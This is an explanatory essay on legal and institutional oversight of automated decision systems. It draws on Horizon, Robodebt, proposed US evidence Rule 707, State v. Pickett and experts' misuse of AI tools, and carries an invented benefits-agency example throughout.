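Forensic investigators concluded in 2024 that there was a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture, the Post Office software that came before Horizon, had caused shortfalls. But as of February 2026 no court had overturned a conviction based on Capture, and only one of 29 known cases had reached the Court of Appeal. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-time campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that people can't be expected to have kept documents for more than 25 years. An expert could perhaps show that Capture was capable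 of causing a shortfall, but without records would struggle to show that it caused one at a particular branch.

### The presumption that computers work

English law used to have the opposite rule. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a prosecutor who relied on a computer document had to show that the computer was operating properly and that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made the document inaccurate. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and the Post Office supported the repeal. It took effect in 2000, the year the Horizon prosecutions began.

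Solicitors Journal cites the barrister Paul Marshall, who traces the mistake to the beliefs that most computer errors are obvious to the user and that most come from what the user typed. Both beliefs were wrong about Horizon, where a subpostmaster saw only a shortfall, which looked the same whether it came from a bug, a typing error or theft.

There is a reasonable argument for some presumption that devices work. Nearly every trial now involves text messages, card payments or phone records, and a defendant could delay proceedings by demanding proof that each device had worked. Prosecutors found section 69 a nuisance for this reason.

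Section 69 was also weaker than it looks. In *R v Shephard* (1993) the House of Lords let a store detective who was not a computer specialist vouch for a shop's tills. If the section had remained in force, a statement from a Fujitsu engineer might well have satisfied it.

Between January and April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for views on reforms that included making the prosecution prove that software was working before a court accepts its output. According to Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025), the ministry also asked how to treat different kinds of digital evidence, and warned that a new rule would not deal with deliberate failures to disclose. That warning is correct, so a duty to hand over the list of known errors might protect defendants better than a certificate that the system worked.

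The presumption still seems to be in force. In September 2026 the government's website still listed the call for evidence as closed, with no sign of a response, and the Starmer government that began it had left office. Solicitors Journal cited a new reason for urgency, a bug in the courts' own administrative software that made evidence disappear or appear to be missing.

### American tests and proposed Rule 707

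American federal judges decide whether a jury may hear an expert at all. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party calling the expert must show that four things are more likely than not:

- The testimony will help the judge or jury.
- It rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It comes from reliable principles and methods.
- It reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

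To judge reliability, courts ask whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, what its error rate is, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. These questions come from the Supreme Court's decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993). Some states still apply the *Frye* test from 1923, which is based mainly on general acceptance.

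Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on AI, but it doesn't clearly cover AI output introduced without an expert, for instance by an officer who ran a face recognition program without knowing how it works. Law professor Jeffrey Bellin points out that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT named the defendant as the culprit (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Legal Theory Blog, 2026).

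Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the four tests of Rule 702 to the machine's output itself. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules published a first version for comment in August 2025. Its chair, Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, described a substantially revised draft the following May:

- It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all "machine-generated" evidence.
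- The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain it, and could use other proof, such as convincing validation tests, only in exceptional circumstances.
- The other side would get notice in time to respond.

Under the draft's explanatory note, judges should consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances like those of the case, what records it keeps and deletes, and whether outsiders have evaluated it. If nobody can explain how the system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, unless studies show a low error rate.

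The US Department of Justice opposes the rule. In a letter, it argued that existing rules are enough and predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. That argument is hard to reconcile with the button-pressing witness. Groups including the ACLU also told the committee that courts, especially criminal courts, already receive AI output without an expert.

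Other critics feared that the rule was too broad. The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, said it could subject ordinary location data and surveillance footage to a costly hearing, according to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Others worried that only wealthy parties could afford the specialists, or that lawyers would use hearings to cause delay. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued nearly the opposite, that the rule would encourage people to offer unreliable machine evidence. This concern was reasonable for the first version, which could have looked like a way to avoid calling an expert, but the revised draft resolves most of it.

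The narrower wording, limited to AI, would probably not have covered Horizon, which was ordinary accounting software that added up transactions. The first version might not have covered it either, because it applied only to output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. Specialists who met the committee on 15 October 2026 struggled to separate AI output from "ordinary uses of software", according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026).

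Bellin would use the hearsay rule instead. Witnesses generally can't repeat what another person told them outside court, and he would extend this rule to an AI system's output, with the usual exceptions for statements that deserve trust. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is to question the speaker in court, and nobody can cross-examine a program. Bellin replies that the exceptions already separate reliable statements from unreliable ones. His approach would cover the witness who repeats ChatGPT's answer, and the court wouldn't first have to decide whether that answer is expert opinion, though it would still need a definition of AI.

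No version of Rule 707 is in force. The committee chose further study over a second round of public comment, and Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported on 3 November that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, a party offering evidence such as an AI-generated estimate of damages usually has to show only that the evidence is relevant and authentic, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026).

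### Source code in *State v. Pickett*

An expert can't test the parts of a program that its supplier keeps secret. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), New Jersey prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how strongly a mixture of several people's DNA points to one suspect. Corey Pickett, accused of murder, asked for the source code, the instructions that programmers write. The developer, Cybergenetics, called the code a trade secret and offered an inspection on strict terms, including a liability of $1 million if the code leaked.

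The company had two good arguments. Researchers had already tested TrueAllele on DNA mixtures whose contributors they knew, which measures accuracy more directly than reading code does. The program also had about 170,000 lines of code, which at ten lines an hour would take one person eight and a half years to read.

The appeal court still ordered access, under a protective order that kept the code confidential. It was not satisfied with validation studies in which the developer had often taken part, and it noted that independent reviewers had found faults in similar programs. One of these, built by New York City's crime laboratory, had an undisclosed function that discarded data in some circumstances. Tests on typical samples could easily miss such a function.

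The ruling binds only courts in New Jersey, and a Californian appeal court had refused a similar request for the same program in 2015. The New Jersey approach seems better where someone could go to prison, because a protective order deals with most of the commercial risk and the defendant has no substitute for a test that the supplier forbids. In a dispute over €1,240, a judge could reasonably want a specific reason to suspect the code before making the same order.

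An expert also needs more than the code. Horizon's faults came to light largely through error logs and support tickets. The cleaner's expert would learn more from a day of running version 4.2 on altered payroll entries than from a month of reading its code. If he could have only two things, he should ask for a working copy and the list of known errors.

### Experts who let AI do the work

In *Kohls v. Ellison*, a challenge to Minnesota's law against election deepfakes, the state's attorney general submitted a statement from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. It cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. Hancock explained that he had used GPT-4o while drafting and had not noticed the invented references. In January 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino excluded the whole statement and refused to allow a corrected version.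 She accepted that the errors were unintentional but said they shattered his credibility with the court.

Other specialists could probably have supported many of the expert's points about deepfakes. The judge still excluded them because the expert had signed under penalty of perjury without checking his sources, and a court relies on an expert partly because it can't check everything he says.

AI can also make an expert's analysis itself unreliable. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case about a family trust, an expert used Microsoft's Copilot to check his damages calculation but could not remember what he had asked it, so nobody could reconstruct the check. The judge then asked Copilot the same question on each of three computers and got three slightly different amounts.

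In a Texas case about a fatal factory explosion, an engineer hired by the manufacturer 3M handed over about 350 pages of ChatGPT history when he was questioned before trial. According to Scarinci Hollenbeck's *How Expert Witness AI Use Ends Up In Discovery* (2026), the history included a request to "show how 3M is 0% at fault". The jury put 30% of the blame on 3M in a verdict of $61.5 million. Nobody can say how much the chat history contributed to that, but the request shows the expert starting from his client's preferred answer, which he could also have done without AI and without leaving a transcript.

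American courts have not settled whether an expert must disclose such a transcript. Federal rules protect drafts of a report but not the "facts or data considered", a phrase courts read broadly, as Scarinci Hollenbeck's *Rule 26 Expert Discovery* (2026) explains. In *Conservation Law Foundation v. Shell*, a magistrate judge ordered an expert's prompts disclosed because the expert had used AI to narrow a large set of documents, which made the prompts part of her method. The order is on hold while a district judge reviews it.

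The magistrate's reasoning is persuasive. If the cleaner's expert used AI to sort 3,850 notices into right and wrong, his instructions would determine the result as much as any formula. He should keep the instructions, files and answers, record the model version, and check a random batch by hand. He should also open every source he cites.

### Choosing the comparison group

Of the invented agency's 3,850 notices, 1,000 were wrong, or 26%. Although the errors are very unevenly spread, the agency's expert could use this overall rate to tell the court that a notice is 74% likely to be right. That sounds like enough to make the cleaner pay in a civil case, where a party has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not.

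| Earnings in the payroll data | Notices | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | 1,540 | 900 | 58% |
| Steady | 2,310 | 100 | 4% |
| All | 3,850 | 1,000 | 26% |

A notice is more likely to be wrong than right for someone with irregular earnings, but it is right about 96% of the time for someone with steady earnings. Quoting the average for both groups would make the agency's case against a claimant with irregular earnings look far too strong, and would overstate the chance of an error sixfold for a claimant with steady earnings. The expert therefore has to say which group the claimant belongs to and how he decided.

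An expert could easily put the cleaner in the wrong group. Her payslips show equal pay in both months, so an expert who relied on them might call her earnings steady and give the court a 4% error rate. But the software received only the combined entry, with nothing for January. The expert should group people by the data the software received, because it makes its mistakes on those data. The cleaner therefore belongs in the first row.

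He could go further and compare her only with people who had combined payroll entries. Of the 472 notices they received, 320 (68%) were wrong. A narrower group resembles her more closely but contains fewer cases. Suppose the expert has only the auditor's random sample of 400 notices, with 160 in the irregular group and 94 of those wrong. His estimate is 59%, with a range of about 51% to 66%. Only 49 notices in the sample are based on combined entries, and 33 of those are wrong, so his estimate for that group is 67%, with a wider range of 53% to 79%.

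He should report both figures and explain his choice of groups, which he should preferably make before he sees the results. With enough ways to divide the notices, an expert on either side could find a group that suits his client. The draft note to Rule 707 raises the same issue for judges, namely whether the training data represent "the population involved in the case at hand".

Even the best group rate is an average, so a court should replace it with better evidence about the claimant herself when there is any. The cleaner has her payslips, so the court can decide her case without a percentage. The rate matters most to claimants who no longer have the documents, like the users of Capture.

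## Where the roles overlap and which must be kept apart

Seven people may have handled part of the cleaner's case by the time an expert testifies about her debt, and several of them did similar work. Officer 117 and the appeal officer both read her file, and the auditor and the system investigator both tested version 4.2. The table compares the seven jobs.

| Role | Examines | Acts | Can change | Answers to | Leaves for the others |
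|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-keeper | Cases and the system | From the first input until deletion | Nothing in the decision; can halt deletion | A manager outside the deciding team | A record they can test |
| Reviewer | One case | Before the decision takes effect | That output | The head of reviews | A decision with reasons, or an escalated file |
| Case investigator | One case | After a flag, usually before the official act | The evidence, and sometimes whether the case goes on | The head of investigations | Independent evidence for and against |
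| Auditor | The system and its use | At any time, including before launch | Nothing directly | A board, a client or parliament | Error rates and a list of faults |
| Appeal officer | One case, sometimes the rule behind it | After a challenge | The decision | A separate manager, or a higher tribunal | A ruling, and a report of any general fault |
| System investigator | The system and everyone it affected | After harm | Usually nothing; some regulators can give orders | Whoever appointed her, or the law that created her office | Causes, and a list of people to repay |
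| Expert witness | An output and the method behind it | During a court case | Nothing; the court decides | The court | An opinion that both sides can challenge |

One person can usually hold two of these jobs, unless the second requires her to look for her own mistakes in the first. The law sometimes allows two jobs to be combined even when that is a bad idea. In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act bars an employee who investigates or prosecutes a case from helping to decide it in a formal agency hearing, but it exempts the heads of agencies. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court let a medical licensing board investigate a doctor and then judge him.

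### Reviewing and investigating one case

A reviewer who phones the cleaner's employer has started to investigate, but this does little harm. If a separate office had to make every such call, cases that one question could settle would take days longer.

The more work an investigator puts into a fraud case, the harder she will find it to see the case as weak, and she also chose what went into the file. So the agency can let one person close a case alone but require someone who didn't gather the evidence to approve any fraud finding. If investigators propose 100 fraud findings a month and the second person spends 40 minutes on each, the reviews will take about 67 hours a month.

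### Second review and internal appeal

A second review cannot replace an internal appeal, because it happens before the claimant knows there is anything to challenge. The second reviewer reads the flag before the debt exists and normally sees only what the first reviewer saw. An internal appeal officer starts after the claimant has objected, and has her explanation and any new documents.

Nobody should hear an appeal against his own approval. Suppose Officer 117 catches half of the wrong flags he reviews. The wrong debts that come back to him on appeal are all ones he missed the first time, so there is no reason to expect him to catch half of them. To correct one, he would also have to admit his mistake in a document his manager reads. A second reviewer who agreed with him has the same problems.

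A colleague from the same team is a better choice, but she may share the team's habits, such as skipping the payslip screen. The internal appeal officer should therefore report to someone other than the head of reviews. The agency should also track how often the independent tribunal cancels debts he has upheld. Frequent cancellations are a good reason to recheck a sample of his dismissals, though they don't prove that he is careless.

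### Auditing and investigating one system

Auditors and system investigators use many of the same methods, and one audit office could do both jobs well.

A firm should not both audit and investigate the same system over the same period. At the invented agency, an update introduced the payroll fault 14 months before the board called for an investigation. If an auditor had passed version 4.2 during those months, the investigator would need to ask why her tests missed the fault. The auditor would then be a witness, and she couldn't investigate her own work. A firm that had never examined the software would not have this conflict.

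### Investigating and testifying

A court may want to hear from the system investigator because she already knows the software. She can safely describe what she did and found. If she also gives an expert opinion, she has to defend her own report, which makes it harder for her to admit a mistake in it. Staff who spoke to her in confidence might also have told her less if they had expected her to testify.

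American rules likewise allow employees of the National Transportation Safety Board to testify about facts from their air accident investigations but not to give opinions. The Horizon prosecutions, in which an engineer testified to both facts and opinions about his employer's system, show why courts need to keep the two apart.

The record-keeper's job conflicts with nearly all the other roles, because the records may contain evidence of what anyone else failed to do. The record-keeper can share an office with reviewers, but the reviewers should not be able to edit the log.

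### Three staff and 50 flags a month

A small organisation can't fill seven posts. A council with three staff and 1% of the invented agency's work would have 50 flags, about 38 notices and one or two appeals a month.

The council should first separate approvals from appeals. Two officers could do this by each reviewing half of the flags and hearing appeals from the other's half, but they might go easy on each other because they know their roles will soon reverse. The council could avoid this by exchanging appeals with a neighbouring council, which would take each council a few hours a month and require a data-sharing agreement.

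The third employee can keep the records if the software writes the log and sends a hash of it to an outside body every night. The council doesn't need a permanent auditor, because an outsider hired once a year could check all the notices from one quarter, about 115, in 77 hours. It can hire a system investigator or an expert if it ever needs one. A council that can't afford this should probably not let software propose debts.

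### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Australia had people in most of these jobs, yet its Robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money between 2015 and 2019. The Department of Human Services (DHS) ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services (DSS) was responsible for the policy and law behind the payments.

*Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by the National Anti-Corruption Commission, describes the calculation. DHS took a person's income for the year from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what she had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, DHS asked her to prove that she had not under-reported. If she couldn't, it demanded money back.

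In this invented example, a student earned A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other 13. She truthfully reported no income while claiming, so she owes nothing. The software, however, divided her A$13,000 by 26 and treated the A$500 average as her income in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, this produces a false overpayment of 0.5 × (500 − 150) = A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 over the 13 fortnights she claimed.

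Her entitlement depended on what she earned in each fortnight, and the average matches that only if her pay was steady. The method can look reasonable because the annual total is correct. Averaging can also hide real overpayments. If she had claimed during the fortnights when she was working and reported no wages, the software would have found only half of them. A mismatch of this kind is a fair reason to ask someone for an explanation. Michigan's unemployment agency made the same mistake of treating it as proof.

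### Robodebt without reviewers or investigators

Before Robodebt, DHS had used averaging in limited circumstances, often after the recipient agreed that the figure matched her real income, according to part of the royal commission's report that Self-Employed Australia republished. Under Robodebt, DHS applied averaging automatically whenever a recipient didn't supply other information that DHS accepted. The predicted savings depended on taking compliance officers out of most cases.

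Those officers had worked as both reviewers and case investigators. Recipients now had to investigate their own cases, and some needed payslips that were years old because the debts went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission called the removal of the human element "a key factor in the harm it did".

### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

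DSS got the earliest warning in 2014, when it obtained legal advice that using averages to calculate entitlement might not be consistent with social security law. A cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015. The royal commission found that the proposal given to the ministers mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

From 2017 the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could replace an agency's decision with its own, ruled against debts based on averaging. DHS neither appealed nor stopped using the method. *Like reading your own obituary*, in The Canberra Times, reports the royal commission's finding that DHS "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". An appeal to the tribunal's second tier would have made the cases public, so the departments also avoided bad publicity by not appealing. Claimants who won got rid of their own debts, but DHS kept sending notices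 to other people.

Elizabeth Bundy, who ran internal reviews at DHS, admitted to the royal commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling (The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023)). Her staff could therefore keep upholding debts on a basis the tribunal had rejected.

Early in 2017, after public criticism, DHS paused the scheme. It hired the consultants PwC to help with operational issues but didn't require them to check whether averaging was lawful. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began his own inquiry and concluded in April that the scheme was consistent with legal and policy requirements. DHS resumed the scheme and ran it for about another 29 months.

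Part of the explanation is that officials misled him. NACC's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) found that Serena Wilson, a senior DSS official, left the 2014 legal advice out of the first reply to his office. DSS later sent the advice but said it concerned a different proposal, which Wilson knew was misleading. His office could still have asked for DSS's 2014 instructions to its lawyers, which would have shown that the proposal was essentially the same.

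In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser in court cases, advised that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. The government then stopped relying on averages alone, and later cancelled the debts and refunded what people had paid.

### Knowledge in one place, power in another

None of the people whose job was to check the scheme had both the knowledge and the power to stop it. Tribunal members understood the legal flaw, but each could cancel only the debt in front of them. The Ombudsman could examine the whole scheme, but could only make recommendations and had been given a false explanation. Cabinet could have refused the scheme, but the proposal did not mention the averaging.

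Some senior officials in the departments knew about the legal advice and could at least have warned a minister. More checkers would not necessarily have made them give that warning. In a preface republished in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the royal commissioner described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide that the scheme had no legal basis, and was equally disheartened that the tribunal, the Ombudsman and two other oversight bodies had not hindered the scheme.

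The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. Several would connect people who know about a fault with people who can fix it:

- Departments should bring tribunal rulings that raise significant legal or policy issues to the attention of senior officials.
- The tribunal should publish its important first-tier rulings on benefits.
- Officials should have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman, who should keep a log of his communications with a department under investigation.
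- The government should consider giving a new or existing body the power to audit automated decisions.

In its *Government response Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle. Habits have changed more slowly. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* (2024) found that none of the four agencies it examined had a public strategy for learning from tribunal rulings, and that some left the rulings to their legal teams. In October 2024 DSS announced that it would apply its own reading of the law when reviewing debts that involved a different calculation, instead of following a tribunal decision from that August. A department that thinks a tribunal is wrong may well be right, but it should ask a court to settle the question. The judge who approved the first Robodebt settlement had made the same point in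 2021.

### Compensation, and two findings of corruption

The government first settled with about 400,000 people in 2020. It agreed to refund more than A$720 million and pay A$112 million in compensation, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. The compensation averaged A$280 per person. The claimants' lawyers reopened the case after the royal commission uncovered new evidence. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of A$3,800 each (SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)).

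Caulfield's *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout* (2026) reported in August that the company that financed the case is challenging a decision to halve its A$71 million commission. AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported plans for a law to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests. Without an exemption, some victims might have lost benefits because of the compensation.

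Holding individuals to account took longer. The royal commission referred six people to the NACC in July 2023. The NACC declined to investigate in 2024, arguing that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and that several inquiries into the same matter could be oppressive and reach inconsistent results (IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals*). That is a serious argument against overlapping investigators. But the NACC's inspector then criticised how its Commissioner, Paul Brereton, had handled a conflict of interest. He had declared his connection with one of the six but stayed involved.

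The NACC opened an investigation in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner. Brereton took no part and didn't see drafts, according to a press release (NACC, 2026). In March 2026 the NACC found that two of the six, Wilson and Mark Withnell, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and the other four had not. Withnell, a DHS manager, had told DSS officers that the scheme would not involve averaging although he knew it would. The NACC was not satisfied that he had meant to mislead the cabinet committee.

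The second investigation produced important new evidence, including statements by both officials. But the law doesn't allow prosecutors to use what the officials told the NACC against them in criminal proceedings. The NACC considered the remaining evidence too weak to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt, so it didn't refer either official for prosecution.

### The moral crumple zone

Junior staff are often easier to blame than senior officials. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

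One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, after which many people blamed the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Elish acknowledges that the operators made mistakes, but argues that they received far more of the blame than their share of control justified.

Officer 117 is in a similar position. He had little time for each file, and his team leader told him to skip the slow payslip screen. If the cleaner's case reached the newspapers, the agency could truthfully say that an officer had approved her debt. He bears some responsibility because he could have waited for the screen to load. But a fair inquiry would compare the blame he receives with what he could realistically have done, and then ask who designed his working day.

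Some reviewers have even less control. Tin Tức's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* reports that Australia's Centre for Public Integrity warned on 5 November 2026 of another Robodebt. One of its examples is a tool that sets how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates their needs, and the assessors who use it aren't allowed to correct a wrong result. Families will complain to the assessor they met. An independent MP introduced a bill in September that would make agencies tell people about automated decisions and let them request a review, but Parliament has not passed it.

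Robodebt had few reviewers to blame, so recipients took much of the blame. If they couldn't find an old payslip, DHS treated the debt as proven.

### Nine reasons to involve a person

An organisation is more likely to create a moral crumple zone if it never decides what the person is there to do. Crootof and colleagues list nine kinds of role:

- **Corrective:** to put right errors, bias, or results that don't fit the situation.
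- **Resilience:** to take over or shut the system down in an emergency.
- **Justificatory:** to give reasons that make the decision more legitimate.
- **Dignitary:** to make sure that people aren't treated as mere data.
- **Accountability:** to carry legal or moral responsibility.
- **Stand-in:** to represent human values, or simply to prove that someone did something.
- **Friction:** to slow the process down.
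- **"Warm body":** to preserve a human job.
- **Interface:** to help people use the system.

Someone can do well in one of these roles and badly in another. A helpline worker who treats the cleaner kindly protects her dignity but may have no power to cancel her debt. Officer 117's job description makes him a corrector, but in practice he mostly provides proof that somebody signed, and he can be blamed.

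Crootof and colleagues also warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to supply the judgment that software lacks, but overlook problems that arise only when the two work together, such as approval fatigue. Crootof and colleagues therefore want the law to regulate the whole system, including training, screens and workload, as it does for railways and nuclear reactors.

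The list of nine roles helps an agency find out what a post is really for, but the agency shouldn't try to fill all nine. Friction and efficiency conflict, and preserving a job doesn't help someone with an incorrect debt. The agency should write down the one or two purposes that matter for each post and test whether the post serves them. For a corrector, that means measuring the share of errors they catch.

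### Justifying a system before using it

Green would move much of the effort to the period before launch. He proposes two stages:

1. The agency writes a justification for using the algorithm in this kind of decision. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights, suits the decision badly or can't be trusted, the agency must not use it, even with a person overseeing it. The agency also needs evidence that the proposed oversight works and that the algorithm improves people's decisions.
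2. It publishes the justification, and may not use the algorithm until the justification has passed a public, democratic review.

At the invented agency, the justification would have had to include the 50% catch rate, and someone would have asked why the agency thought that rate was good enough.

Robodebt partly supports this proposal. Ministers approved the scheme before it began, so advance approval alone would not have stopped it. Publication might have, because welfare lawyers who read that DHS would divide annual income by 26 could have spotted the problem in 2015. But officials who hide averaging from the cabinet might also leave it out of a public document. The royal commission recommended that proposals for such schemes be accompanied by legal advice on whether new legislation is needed, which addresses that risk more directly.

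Delay is a serious objection to requiring approval, because waiting can also harm claimants. If the invented agency had to wait three months for approval of the update that repairs its payroll fault, it would send another 960 wrong notices in that time. It should be free to stop notices or fix a known fault at once and seek approval afterwards. An agency should get approval before it starts using a system or extends it to new people.

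Keeping the jobs separate also costs money. If the invented agency's appeal officers spend two hours on each of 157 appeals at €40 an hour, they cost €12,560 a month. The 1,000 wrong debts, by comparison, come to €1.24 million if each is as large as the cleaner's. But the 910 wrong debts that still stand bring in up to €1.13 million a month, so the agency's budget office may count two costs, the officers' pay and the income lost when they cancel a debt. For that reason, an agency shouldn't be the only one to decide how much checking it can afford.

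Much of Robodebt's reported cost to the government, more than A$2.4 billion, is money that people never owed, so the figure is less useful for comparison than it appears. Compensation and the costs of the second settlement come to about A$660 million, which is closer to what the failure cost.

With seven people checking, each may also assume that someone else has dealt with a problem. A reviewer may approve a doubtful flag because the claimant can appeal, and an appeal officer may assume a debt is correct because a reviewer approved it. The jobs should stay separate, but one named manager should have the power to stop the system, receive every warning about it and reply in writing by a fixed date. At the invented agency, that manager would have received the helpline worker's note in the third month, and would have had to stop the notices or give a signed reason for continuing.
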